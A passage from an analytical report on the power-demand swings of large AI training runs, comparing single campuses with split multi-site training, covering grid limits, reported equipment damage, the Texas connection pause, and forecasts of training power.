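
total fluctuation = one site's fluctuation × √(N × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]),

where ρ is the correlation between any two sites, from 0 for independent swings to 1 for swings in step. The table applies it to 23 sites.

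| Correlation between sites | Total, relative to one site | Share of the synchronous total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.8 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 13.2 | 57% |
| 1 | 23 | 100% |

Even a weak correlation between sites removes much of the benefit of splitting a run. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that sites could become correlated through shared scheduling software, electrical interaction between nearby sites, or weather that affects their cooling in the same way. They simulated three sites of 200 to 250 MW on the 39-bus system with a correlation of about 0.4. Grid frequency fell by up to 0.15 Hz, even though each site had a battery with a power rating equal to its demand. They chose the correlation, so the simulation does not measure how strongly real sites are correlated.

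*Modal Analysis of Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data Center-Dominated Power Systems* (Chaudhary, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) used the same three locations but let the jobs run independently. In its simulations, frequency stayed within 0.07 Hz of normal. Over 10-second windows, the correlation between two sites ranged from almost −1 to almost +1, with an average near zero. Some of that range is expected by chance, since each phase of the jobs lasted 2 to 30 seconds and a 10-second window contains few changes. But the grid responds to chance alignments the same way it would to planned ones.

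How long two learners stay aligned depends on their step lengths. Learners with steps of 4.8 and 4.9 seconds move in and out of alignment about every four minutes, and in each cycle their combined swing stays above 90% of the full sum for a little over a minute. That is long enough for a lightly damped 0.2 Hz oscillation to grow almost to its full size, so the typical combined swing understates the oscillation two learners can cause.

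When there are many learners, their power swings rarely line up closely. For 23 learners whose timing keeps shifting at random, the combined swing exceeds twice its typical size about 1.8% of the time, or 26 minutes a day. It exceeds half the size it would reach if they were all in step for about five minutes a day.

These figures also depend on where the sites are. Ko and Zhu (2026), in *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads*, multiply each site's swing by the grid's sensitivity at that location. They add the results directly for the worst case, and add their squares when frequency and timing are random. The worst case assumes the timing that does the most harm at a given point on the grid. For sites at opposite ends of an oscillation, that means swinging out of step. Independent learners can drift into that timing, but a synchronous run cannot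 because its job fixes the timing. Ko and Zhu also find that moving fluctuations to less sensitive locations can substantially reduce the oscillation, even if the total fluctuation stays the same.

### Independent learners on one campus

Learners' swings also partly cancel when the learners share a campus. If 23 learners ran on one 10 GW campus, its typical swing would also fall from 4 GW to 0.83 GW. With four learners it would fall by half, and with eight by about 65%. Separate sites would still have a smaller swing at each connection, 174 MW compared with 830 MW, but that is true of a synchronous run too. Asynchronous training therefore also makes one large campus easier to connect, so it is not in itself a reason to build several sites.

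Independent learners also stop one electrical failure from spreading through a campus. If each of the five 1 GW blocks in the earlier example had its own learner, one failure would cut the load on the grid by 1 GW instead of 2.5 to 2.9 GW. A voltage dip could still disconnect all five blocks.

The original DiLoCo would reduce the swings less than Decoupled DiLoCo, because its learners all stop for each exchange and then start the next round together. If their step lengths differ by 1%, two learners take about 50 steps to drift half a step apart. With 100 steps between exchanges, they would be nearly aligned for much of each round.

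On a single campus, an operator could in principle reduce the swings more than random timing would by staggering the learners. Suppose eight learners have 4.8-second steps with 0.65-second pauses, spaced evenly. One or two of them would be pausing at any moment, so total power would vary by only one learner's swing, an eighth of the swing if all eight paused together. The operator would have to keep all the steps equally long and control their timing to within a fraction of a second. Staggering learners between distant sites would be riskier, because it could put the power swings at the two ends of an inter-area oscillation half a cycle apart.

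Dividing a site's work can also move the swings to other frequencies. In a 2025 study, Ko and Zhu reduced the main training job's share of AI computing from 90% to 60% and added smaller jobs. Fluctuations near 1 Hz shrank, but those near 0.5 and 1.8 Hz grew. Whether that helps depends on the local grid's natural frequencies.

A campus using asynchronous training would still need batteries or power floors to meet a strict limit on swings. With 23 learners, a 10 GW campus would typically swing by 83 times the 10 MW limit proposed in Texas. It could manage with less storage, however, because equipment sized for twice the typical swing would be enough for all but about 26 minutes a day, and the chips could burn extra power during those minutes. But in the tests described earlier, the loss of model quality with eight learners was equivalent to about 35% more computing, which would cost far more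 than the batteries saved.

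## What developers have built and which limits they met

Developers have so far dealt with power swings mainly by adding equipment at each site, but that equipment has not always withstood them. In *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) reported for Bloomberg that batteries, generators and cooling systems at AI data centers are failing or wearing out early. She spoke to more than three dozen people in the United States and Europe, including power suppliers, developers, utilities, insurers and regulators. Almost all said the physical stress on the facilities was evident. The details come from far fewer people, some unnamed and some with products to sell.

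| Reported problem | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| Broken cranks on small gas engines | Several unnamed people |
| Cracked gas turbines at xAI's Colossus in Memphis | One unnamed person |
| Cracked turbines at much smaller UK sites | Head of GeoPura, which supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth power |
| Batteries replaced within months or even weeks | The Uptime Institute, which advises on reliability, and others who work with operators |
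| Uptime closer to 80% at some sites | One unnamed person who works on financing data centers |
| Demand briefly 50% above design capacity | Founder of Heron Power, which is developing equipment to manage fluctuations |
| First power at a West Texas campus moved from 2027 to 2028 | Head of Joulent, which is developing the campus |

The 50% figure deserves the most caution. Malik cites no measurement for it, and it is far above the 10% by which a GB200 chip can exceed its rating. The two percentages have different baselines, however, since the 50% is relative to a site's design capacity.

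The reported turbine damage at Colossus is plausible, because a few on-site turbines absorb swings in power demand that a large grid would spread over many more machines. But repeated heating and cooling can also crack turbines. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not respond to Bloomberg. The same unnamed person said the site had batteries to smooth the swings and reduce strain on the turbines.

If batteries last only months, smoothing would cost more than the earlier estimates. Replacing the $59 million, 250 MW battery every six months would cost $590 million over five years, or about 2% of the price of the racks at a 1 GW site. Replacing it every month would cost about $3.5 billion, or 13%. Malik does not give the type or size of the batteries that failed. A small backup battery that has to smooth the power swings in every training step would wear out much faster than one built for constant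 cycling.

A site with 80% uptime is out of service for 73 days a year. At the rack cost estimated earlier, a 1 GW site would waste about $1.1 billion of computing a year, several times the five-year cost of most smoothing methods. The person who gave the 80% figure did not say how much of the lost time power swings caused. Several people told Malik that developers in a hurry install too few of the batteries, capacitors and flywheels that could steady the load. If they are right, developers could avoid much of the damage without shrinking the sites.

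### The West Texas delay

Joulent is developing a 2.67 GW campus with the energy company Chevron. Joulent's head, Chris James, told Bloomberg that extra time for engineering had delayed the first power delivery by a year. According to the version of Malik's article that Fortune published on 6 August 2026, the reason for the delay was Microsoft's requirement for 99.999% reliability, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year.

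Malik's revised version, *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, omits that requirement. It adds James's statement that developers cannot build data centers and their power supply independently, because the load, generation, storage, controls and grid connection affect one another.

This is the best-documented case of power engineering delaying a multi-gigawatt site, but James did not say how much of the extra time was for handling power swings from training. The delay is also weak evidence of what a utility would accept. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, describes Chevron's plant for Microsoft as grid-free. If that is the same project, as seems likely, the developers were trying to make an isolated power plant extremely reliable and had no limit on swings at a grid connection to meet. They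 accepted a later start, and neither version of the article mentions a smaller campus.

### The claim that training swings led to refusals

Refusal of a project on stability grounds would be stronger evidence of a binding limit than broken equipment. Jensen and colleagues claim that such refusals have happened, but their only reference is a 2025 news article by Dan Swinhoe of Data Center Dynamics. Its headline is about the rejection of a 100 MW gas-powered campus in North Carolina.

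The project is almost certainly one that Energy Storage Solutions proposed for the town of Tarboro, because the state, fuel and outcome match. Baxtel's *Energy Storage Solutions*, an entry in an industry directory, lists four 25 MW and four 50 MW units, so the four 25 MW units would account for the 100 MW. The campus would have generated its own electricity from gas and included a 250 MW battery.

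The town council refused a special-use permit. According to Baxtel, council members said they had not done enough research to make an informed decision, and residents feared for the town's serenity and character. Data Center Frontier's *Community Watch* (2025) reports a 6–1 vote after more than five hours of deliberation, under a court-like procedure that limited the council to factual evidence and expert testimony. Neither account mentions power swings or grid instability.

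The developer's next project makes a refusal over instability even less likely. Energy Storage Solutions later planned a $19 billion AI campus about five miles away, also with gas generation. Carolina Public Press' *Finding hope in Edgecombe after latest job creator doesn't pan out* quotes a local official, Evans, in support of it. Evans said the area had turned down another data center because it would have created few jobs and used up the available electrical capacity, which is a concern about supply rather than stability.

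Other projects were refused for similar reasons during the same period. In College Station, Texas, the city council unanimously rejected a land sale for a 600 MW data center after residents objected to noise, demands on utilities, and possible effects on property values and health. Data Center Frontier cites an estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed more than $64 billion of US projects, mainly over utility bills, water, noise and property values. Utilities may have privately turned away training sites over grid stability, but the case Jensen and colleagues cite does not support their claim.

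### Colossus and Abilene

xAI built Colossus 1 in a few months with mobile gas turbines, so it could start training without a grid connection. The site has since connected to the grid, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), and sells computing to Anthropic. Colossus 2 uses gas turbines as well, and in July 2026 Elon Musk bought a mobile gas turbine company.

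On-site generation also brought delays. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin* reports that permits can take a year or more and that generating equipment has long lead times. Musk reduced the permit risk by placing Colossus 2 near the Tennessee-Mississippi border, where he could apply for permits in both states and draw power from both.

The reported obstacles at Colossus are grid connection delays, permits and equipment. Swings in power demand were an engineering problem that xAI handled with batteries. Colossus 2 still became the largest operating site in Epoch AI's database, so any damage to turbines did not lead xAI to stop at a smaller size.

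Several customers share the site's chips, so its growth is weaker evidence about synchronous training. Axios reports that Google buys computing there, in addition to the companies that Epoch AI lists.

Oracle told investors on 10 September that six of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Abilene campus in Texas were ready. Kern reports that Epoch AI converts this to 618 MW, or 103 MW per building. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, which would bring the campus to 824 MW, but Oracle has not confirmed this.

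Tom's Hardware says permits reportedly delayed the campus, and Axios says it reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Those outages resemble the failures in Malik's article, so power swings may have contributed, but neither Tom's Hardware nor Axios says so or mentions a utility limit on swings or load loss.

### Meta's larger sites

Meta ran into power swings at a much smaller scale, in a cluster with 24,000 H100 chips and about 30 MW of computing equipment. Its paper on the Llama 3 models, quoted by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, reports that tens of thousands of chips changing power together can cause instant fluctuations of tens of megawatts. Meta described this as an ongoing challenge for larger models. At the 667 W per chip estimated earlier, the cluster's full swing would be 16 MW, more than the 10 MW that ERCOT has proposed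 as a limit for any single load.

Meta still went on to build larger clusters, and its planned Hyperion site in Louisiana would have more than 50 times the capacity of the Llama 3 cluster.

The documented obstacle at Hyperion is power supply, which fits Zuckerberg's account of energy as the limit on Meta's clusters. Data Center Frontier reports that Louisiana's Public Service Commission approved a plan by the utility Entergy Louisiana to build gas turbines and a transmission line to support the site. New turbines near the site add supply, but swings in Hyperion's demand could strain their shafts, so Meta will still need to smooth that demand if it runs large synchronous jobs there.

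### Fairwater in Wisconsin and Atlanta

Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centers to work together across long distances. The sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles apart, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fiber network between them, with more sites to follow. Microsoft deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, some of it new and some bought years earlier, increasing its total fiber mileage by more than 25% in a year.

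Microsoft says the availability of land and power makes it attractive, and by now necessary, to spread the work across locations. Its *Infinite scale* says that large training jobs are outgrowing the "power and space constraints of a single facility". Neither announcement gives power swings or the risk of load loss as a reason to build far apart.

Microsoft treats the swings as a separate problem. It says it developed filler computation, power thresholds enforced by the GPUs, and on-site energy storage with industry partners to address them. Linking the sites does not remove the need for these remedies. Together the two sites would have about 2.9 GW of computing equipment in 2028. Based on the server readings used earlier, one synchronous job across all of it would make demand on the Eastern grid swing by about 1.7 GW without smoothing.

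Microsoft chose its Atlanta site for the reliable utility supply, which let it leave out on-site generators and UPS systems for the GPUs. This saved money and construction time. The company expects 99.99% availability there at the usual cost of 99.9%. Availability of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes of interruption a year, ten times as much as the requirement reported for West Texas allows.

Leaving out the UPS also removes the equipment that disconnected data centers from the grid in Northern Virginia. Without a UPS, GPUs stay on the grid during a voltage dip unless their power supplies cannot bridge it, in which case they shut down. Microsoft does not say how deep or how long a dip the Atlanta servers can withstand.

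There is clearer evidence for the network than for joint training across its sites. Microsoft quotes one of its managers, Alistair Speirs, as saying that a network of sites supports a single job, but neither announcement names a model that Microsoft or OpenAI trained across Wisconsin and Atlanta. The network also lets Microsoft assign pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation to different sites.

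None of these accounts shows that a developer has trained a complete frontier model across sites as far apart as the two Fairwaters. Google gives no distances for its Gemini runs, and NVIDIA's run between Chicago and Ashburn was only a test of speed.

### The pause in Texas

Texas has stopped large data centers from connecting to the grid, at least for now. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking a connection before any could move forward, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, its first group study of how much power it could allocate to large projects. It also stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to start drawing grid power, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large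 Loads*.

Abbott warned in his letter that rapid load growth could endanger the "reliability and stability of the Texas electric grid", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. He also said the audit was necessary because some data centers had failed to complete a state survey of water and power use, according to Texas Lawbook. Only 28 of the 377 companies that received the survey had replied, Jacobs writes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

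Abbott's concern about stability seems to have been mainly the total amount of new demand. Large customers had requested 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists the information he requested: financing, projected power use, on-site generation, water use, effects on neighbours and ownership. The list does not include power swings, ramp rates or the ability to stay connected through voltage dips.

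Much of that demand may never appear. In September, ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in the top tier of its study and 158 projects totalling 127.9 GW in a second tier. It excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 GW. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission, had said in June that much of the requested load would not come to Texas.

As of 28 November, no public notice had lifted the pause on grid connections, according to National Law Review. A separate halt to environmental permits began on 21 September and ended by 16 November. ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, but the grid connection pause could last longer. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election, promised during her campaign to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.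 She takes office on 19 January.

The order is meant to protect the grid, but it exempts projects that generate all their own power and does not apply outside ERCOT's territory, for example in El Paso. It therefore gives developers a reason to build isolated power plants, where swings are hardest on the generators. Some of the largest campuses may as a result adopt the arrangement that led to the reported turbine damage and the West Texas delay.

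Dividing a campus among several Texas sites would do little to avoid the pause, because keeping every site below 75 MW would take at least 14 sites per gigawatt. A developer could instead add sites in other states, but New York had already imposed a year-long halt on similar projects in July, according to IBTimes UK.

### Where the published views differ

Choukse and colleagues, who include researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, call power stabilisation a critical bottleneck. Epoch AI expects developers to build large single sites first and to split training runs across sites beyond about 10 GW. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business Azure, argues that developers already need to train across regions.

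Choukse and colleagues call stabilisation a bottleneck, but this does not imply a maximum site size. If the remedies that Microsoft lists for Fairwater work at scale, every large site must solve this problem before it connects, but Epoch AI can still be right that single sites will keep growing. The two views would conflict only if no available equipment could meet the utility's limits at a larger site.

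Epoch AI and Russinovich disagree more directly about when splitting training across sites becomes worthwhile. In late 2024 Russinovich told Semafor that training across data centers was inevitable and might in some cases be the only feasible way to train the largest models. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed* reports that he expected these data centers to be fairly close together. A year later Microsoft was linking sites 700 miles apart, and he said training now needed "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that".

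In 2028, the two Fairwater sites together would total less than a third of Epoch AI's 10 GW. If Microsoft trains one large model on both, it will have split a run much earlier than Epoch AI expects. Microsoft sells access to these linked sites, so Russinovich has a commercial reason to promote distributed training. But the company has also paid for the fiber, which is better evidence of its intentions than a statement.

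Microsoft is still planning large single sites. The planned Wisconsin campus is more than three times the Atlanta site's present size, and the West Texas campus would be larger still. This is consistent with a developer taking as much power as each location can deliver by a given date and then connecting the locations. Such a developer would decide whether to split training based on how quickly each location can supply power, so splitting could be worthwhile well below the largest size a single site could eventually reach.

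## Cost, delay and the growth of training compute

The choice between one campus and several depends on how much each costs, how long training takes, and when the power arrives. The table compares the two options for a single synchronous run at three sizes, measured by full power demand. An asterisk marks a guess.

| | 1 GW, one site | 1 GW, two sites | 5 GW, one site | 5 GW, five sites | 10 GW, one site | 10 GW, 23 sites |
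|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smoothing, share of rack cost | 1–3% | 1–3% | 1–3%* | 1–3%* | 1–3%* | 1–3%* |
| Network between sites | – | $0.2 billion* | – | $0.7 billion* | – | $2.6 billion |
| Training time added by the exchange | – | 4%* | – | 4–5%* | – | 4.5% |
| Full power available | now | now | 2028–2029* | 2028* | 2029–2031* | 2029* |
| Time lost if each site is up 99% of the time | 1% | 2% | 1% | 5% | 1% | 21% |
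| Largest sudden load loss | 1 GW | 0.7 GW | 5 GW | 2.6 GW | 10 GW | 4.3 GW |
| Sites that need permits | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 23 |

Smoothing power demand costs about the same for one site or several, because a synchronous run pauses at every site at the same time. The network costs are guesses, based on the unit costs of the 10 GW design, for a 1,000 km link between two sites and a 2,000 km ring of five. They are probably too high, because they assume the same bandwidth as that design, 6 petabits per second, and smaller runs would need less. Even so, the network adds only about 1% to the cost of the data centers and racks.

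The dates are the least certain figures. The single-site dates start from Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, the largest planned for 2028, and assume that the capacity of the largest site then grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 a year. The lower rate matches the growth from Colossus 2's present capacity to Wisconsin's planned capacity, and the higher rate matches Epoch AI's finding that capacity doubles every ten months. Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has started, so a larger campus could still open in 2028 or 2029. The multi-site dates assume that one developer could use most of a programme like Stargate, which should exceed 9 GW across seven locations by 2029.

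The load losses assume that a fault disconnects one whole site and that demand at the others falls by 40% when the run stalls. The row on lost time assumes that the run stops whenever any site is down.

### What decides at each size

At 1 GW, splitting a training run across sites slows it by about 4% and gains the developer nothing if one campus can supply the power, as Colossus 2 and New Carlisle already can. Epoch AI adds that one campus is safer if training methods change. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but a method that needs heavy communication may work only there. A developer would split a 1 GW run mainly if no single location could deliver the power soon enough.

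At 5 GW, the delivery date matters most. Even the largest campus planned for 2028 would draw at most about 3.4 GW. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that utilities, transmission lines and grid connections can take years to meet data-center demand. Five 1 GW sites would give the developer a wider choice of locations, but each would still face the connection queue, since each is far above the 200 MW at which requests take more than 55 months. Epoch AI notes that utilities hesitate to sign very large contracts and build lines for a customer who may go bankrupt or need less power than expected. If the load were split across several regions, utilities could replace a lost customer more easily.

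Smaller sites can also use spare capacity. Epoch AI cites a 2025 estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could supply 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year, when other demand peaks. A training run split across 23 sites would lose up to 506 hours a year, or 5.8%, if each site cut back at a different time and the whole run waited for it. If the other sites kept training, the run would lose about 0.25%.

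At 10 GW, the amount of power available in one place determines whether a cluster can stay on a single site. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the capacity of the largest US power station at around 7 GW. The strongest transmission corridors carry no more than that, so a 10 GW campus would need several large supplies in the same place. In Texas, it would also have to keep 68% of its demand connected through a grid fault.

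Splitting a 10 GW training run across 23 sites avoids the problem of supplying that much power to one site, but the developer then needs software that can keep training when a site drops out. Without it, the run loses far more time to failures than to exchanging data between sites.

The cost of obtaining permits is hard to estimate. Epoch AI notes that a developer with many sites must follow different rules, find skilled workers in each place and obtain permits for fiber across state lines. A single site needs fewer permits, but one refusal can end the project. Uptime Institute expects half of all proposals above 100 MW to go ahead, and half of those to reach their planned capacity (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026).

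If a developer proposes ten 1 GW sites, each with an independent 50% chance of going ahead, it has a 95% chance of getting at least three but only about a one in a thousand chance of getting all ten. A single 10 GW proposal with the same odds would have a 50% chance of providing the full 10 GW and a 50% chance of providing nothing. Splitting therefore reduces the risk only if the developer proposes more sites than it needs or accepts a smaller run. Proposals from large technology companies probably do better than average, but *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that local opposition and shortages of labour and equipment threaten even these projects.

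### Forecasts of the largest training run

The main forecast of training power comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), working with Epoch AI. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) estimates that GPT-4 trained on a cluster that drew 22 MW in early 2023, and that Grok 3 and Grok 4 trained in a data center with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. It expects the largest run to need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. The forecast rests on a simple relationship between annual growth factors:

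power growth = compute growth / (hardware efficiency growth × run length growth).

Training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. EPRI assumes that each year chips will do 33–52% more computing per unit of energy and training runs will get 10–20% longer. The power needed for the largest run would therefore grow more slowly than compute, by a factor of between 2.3 (4.2 / (1.52 × 1.20)) and 2.9 (4.2 / (1.33 × 1.10)) a year. A simulation that also varies the growth in compute gives a central estimate of 2.6, with 80% of the results between 2.2 and 2.9. At the central rate, the largest run would need roughly 10 GW in 2030.

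Most of this range lies above the historical growth rate of 2.2, mainly because EPRI expects run length to grow more slowly than before. Many runs already last about 100 days, and a developer who trains for much longer may fall behind competitors. EPRI acknowledges that developers might respond by using less compute instead of adding chips, which would also slow the growth in power.

Neither EPRI nor Epoch AI appears to have revised the 4–16 GW range in 2026. Ostrovsky repeated in July that frontier training could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. But estimates of total demand have risen. The 2025 forecast put US AI capacity at more than 50 GW by 2030, and Ostrovsky says it could reach 100 GW.

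*Powering Intelligence 2026* (EPRI, 2026) puts the load of all US data centers, not only those for AI, at 45–94 GW in 2030, up from 21–22 GW in 2024. That range is 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios. The new scenarios depend on how many projects developers complete. According to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low scenario counts most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario counts all projects under construction, three-quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning. Growth in total load makes a 10 GW training run easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that any one site could host it.

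None of these forecasts includes a limit on the size of a single site. EPRI's 2025 paper does not model power supply, and says only that obtaining more than a few gigawatts at one site "may be extremely difficult". It suggests distributed training as a way around this, and cites a statement by Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's leaders, that Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several metropolitan areas. In its summary of the forecast, Epoch AI says that growth at the upper end may not be feasible by 2030. Ostrovsky expects developers to link data centers by fiber once they outgrow a single power plant. The forecasts therefore assume, mostly implicitly, that either sites will keep growing or training can be split across them.

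If the largest training run draws 100 MW in early 2025 and that figure grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, the largest run will outgrow the planned Wisconsin campus between early 2028 and mid-2029. Before then, a limit of about 3 GW on single sites would hardly affect the forecast. EPRI also notes that companies may build larger campuses than their runs need, for flexibility, and use the remaining chips for smaller models or for serving users.

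Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster than its power, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, although errors in its site estimates mean the true rate could be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1. It expects no site to exceed Colossus 2 by much until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion would then raise the record to the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips at the start of 2028. That would still be three to four months behind the fitted trend, which reaches about 5.3 million by then, although Epoch AI calls it a return to trend.

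### How a limit affects growth

Suppose no site can exceed a fixed size, and developers split larger runs at efficiency e, the share of the compute that remains useful after splitting. Each run then has e times the useful compute of an unsplit run with the same power, but power keeps growing at the same rate. If power grows by a factor g each year, growth makes up the loss after t years, where e × gᵗ = 1. This gives

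t = ln(1/e) / ln(g).

For e = 0.95 and g = 2.5, the delay t is 0.056 years, or 20 days. Across EPRI's range of growth rates, it is 18 to 24 days. The delay in reaching a given amount of training compute is shorter, about 13 days, because better chips and longer runs bring its growth to 4.2-fold a year.

The table applies the formula to other losses, with g at 2.5 and a fixed budget, so a cost of 1% means 1% fewer chips.

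| Loss | Compute lost | Equivalent delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Network between sites | 1% | 4 days |
| Smoothing | 1–3% | 4–12 days |
| Synchronous training across sites | 5% | 20 days |
| DiLoCo with four learners | 9% | 38 days |
| 23 sites, run stops for every failure | 21% | 3 months |
| DiLoCo with eight learners | 26% | 4 months |
| Power arrives one year late | 60% | 1 year |

The network and the slower exchange together add about 25 days, so splitting a synchronous run is worthwhile if it makes the power available a month sooner. Even DiLoCo with eight learners, which the earlier tests suggest needs about 35% more compute, would be better than waiting six months for a single site.

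If power arrives a year late, the training run has 2.5 times less power than the trend would give. If the developer has already bought the chips, they will be a year old when the site opens. Because chips improve by 33–52% a year, the shortfall then grows to a factor of 3.3 to 3.8. A delay like the one reported in West Texas would have this effect on a developer that planned its largest run there and had no other site.

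Stargate illustrates how much time splitting a training run across sites could save. Its largest site on Epoch AI's list, in New Mexico, would have 1,750 MW of computing equipment, while the whole programme would total more than 9 GW. A single site growing 2.5-fold a year from New Mexico's size would take about 1.3 to 1.8 years to match the whole programme, depending on whether the 9 GW includes cooling. An actual run would save less time, because OpenAI will also need much of that capacity for experiments and for serving its users.

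The formula assumes that a delay shifts the entire trend, which is too pessimistic for a single project. If one company's campus is late, another company may set the record. A developer can also catch up when several delayed sites open together, as Epoch AI's projection for late 2027 and early 2028 implies. A one-year delay lowers the long-run forecast by a factor of 2.5 only if it affects most of the leading developers and they never catch up.

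A developer who can neither enlarge a site nor split the run could train for longer. Extending a run from 200 to 400 days doubles its compute, about the same gain as nine months of growth in power. But the model arrives 200 days later, and the developer cannot do this repeatedly. EPRI cites a 2022 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues that put the longest sensible run at 14 to 15 months, because a run that started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one. Splitting the run achieves more and delays the model far less.

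### If only part of training can be split

The 20-day result assumes that every stage of training can run across several sites. Suppose only a share s of the compute can be spread this way, such as the compute used to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, and the rest has to run at the largest site. Total compute per model then cannot exceed 1 / (1 − s) times what the largest site can do in the time available, however many other sites the developer adds. This limit applies even if the developer runs the two parts at the same time for successive models.

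If 40% of the work can move to other sites, as in the earlier example where reinforcement learning takes half the compute, total compute can reach at most 1.67 times the largest site's compute, which equals about seven months of growth. If only 16% can move, the ceiling is 1.19 times, or a little over two months. Splitting part of the work therefore delays the effect of a site limit but does not remove it.

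The next table assumes a trend that reaches 10 GW in 2030 and a limit of 3 GW per site, which is about the full demand of the largest campus now planned.

| Case | Equivalent power in 2030 | Behind trend |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 GW limit, whole run split at e = 0.95 | 9.5 GW | 20 days |
| 3 GW limit, 40% of the work moves | 5 GW | 9 months |
| No site limit, all power one year late | 4 GW | 1 year |
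| 3 GW limit, no splitting | 3 GW | 1.3 years |

If the run isn't split across sites, it falls another year behind every year. Its compute would still grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8 a year instead of 4.2, but only through better chips and longer training.

Developers could raise this limit by shifting towards work that is easy to divide. If rollouts and synthetic data took up 80% of the compute, the ceiling would rise to five times the largest site's compute, which is equivalent to about 21 months of growth. Experiments can also run at other sites. Ostrovsky reports estimates for OpenAI and two Chinese developers in which final training runs account for less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute. A site limit would therefore not affect most of a developer's research, even if it stopped the largest pre-training run from growing.

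### If the limit covers a region

Some limits, such as the Texas threshold for sudden load loss and the state's pause on connections, apply to all the load in an area. A developer can avoid them only by splitting a run between regions, and the distance adds little to the efficiency lost by splitting. By late November, a developer with no site outside Texas would have lost almost four months to the pause, equivalent to a factor of 1.3 in power.

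A limit on total load in every region would be much harder to avoid. EPRI's scenarios imply that US data-center load will grow by 13–28% a year between 2024 and 2030, while it forecasts that the power demand of the largest run will grow by at least 120% a year. A 10 GW run would take between 11% and 22% of US data-center load in 2030. If both trends continued, the largest run would need more power than all US data centers combined by some point between 2032 and 2034. Splitting the run among US sites can't prevent that, so growth of 2.5-fold a year has to slow soon after 2030 unless total supply grows much faster or the run spreads across several countries.

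Cost may limit the growth of training runs before the grid does. At Epoch AI's prices for data centers and racks, a run of 4–16 GW would need a cluster costing roughly $100 billion to $380 billion. EPRI also warns that splitting a run across sites cannot sustain growth indefinitely, because the chips become too expensive.

### If every site waits for equipment

A shortage of electrical equipment delays several small sites as well as one large one. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that power constraints and equipment shortages will delay 30–50% of data center projects in 2026. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late. In July 2026, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* still reported that up to half of the year's planned capacity could be late.

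*Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) cites Sightline figures showing that developers planned to open at least 16 GW of capacity in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months. *SUA riscă să piardă cursa pentru dominația AI cu China* (Antena 3, 2026), a Romanian account of Bloomberg's reporting, puts the planned total at 12 GW, with about a third under construction. Both accounts imply that developers could not finish most of the planned capacity on time.

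Antena 3 reports waits of up to five years for large transformers, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data center's cost, but one missing part can stop the project. If every leading developer had to wait an extra two and a half years, the largest training run would use about a tenth of the compute it would have used on trend. That is a worst case, since developers can order early or import transformers. US imports of large transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. The largest AI projects still go from empty land to operation in under two years, so they must be avoiding the longest waits.

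A battery shortage is the only shortage that could make a manageable swing limit binding. Without batteries, power floors and filler computation may not reduce swings enough to meet a limit as strict as the proposed 10 MW. Splitting the run would barely reduce the need for batteries. To bring every site within 10 MW, a single 10 GW campus would have to remove 3,990 MW of swing, while 23 sites would have to remove 3,770 MW in total, which is less than 6% below the single-campus figure. A battery shortage would therefore slow synchronous training at one site or many, and smaller sites would mainly help if their utilities had looser limits.

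### Oversight of split runs

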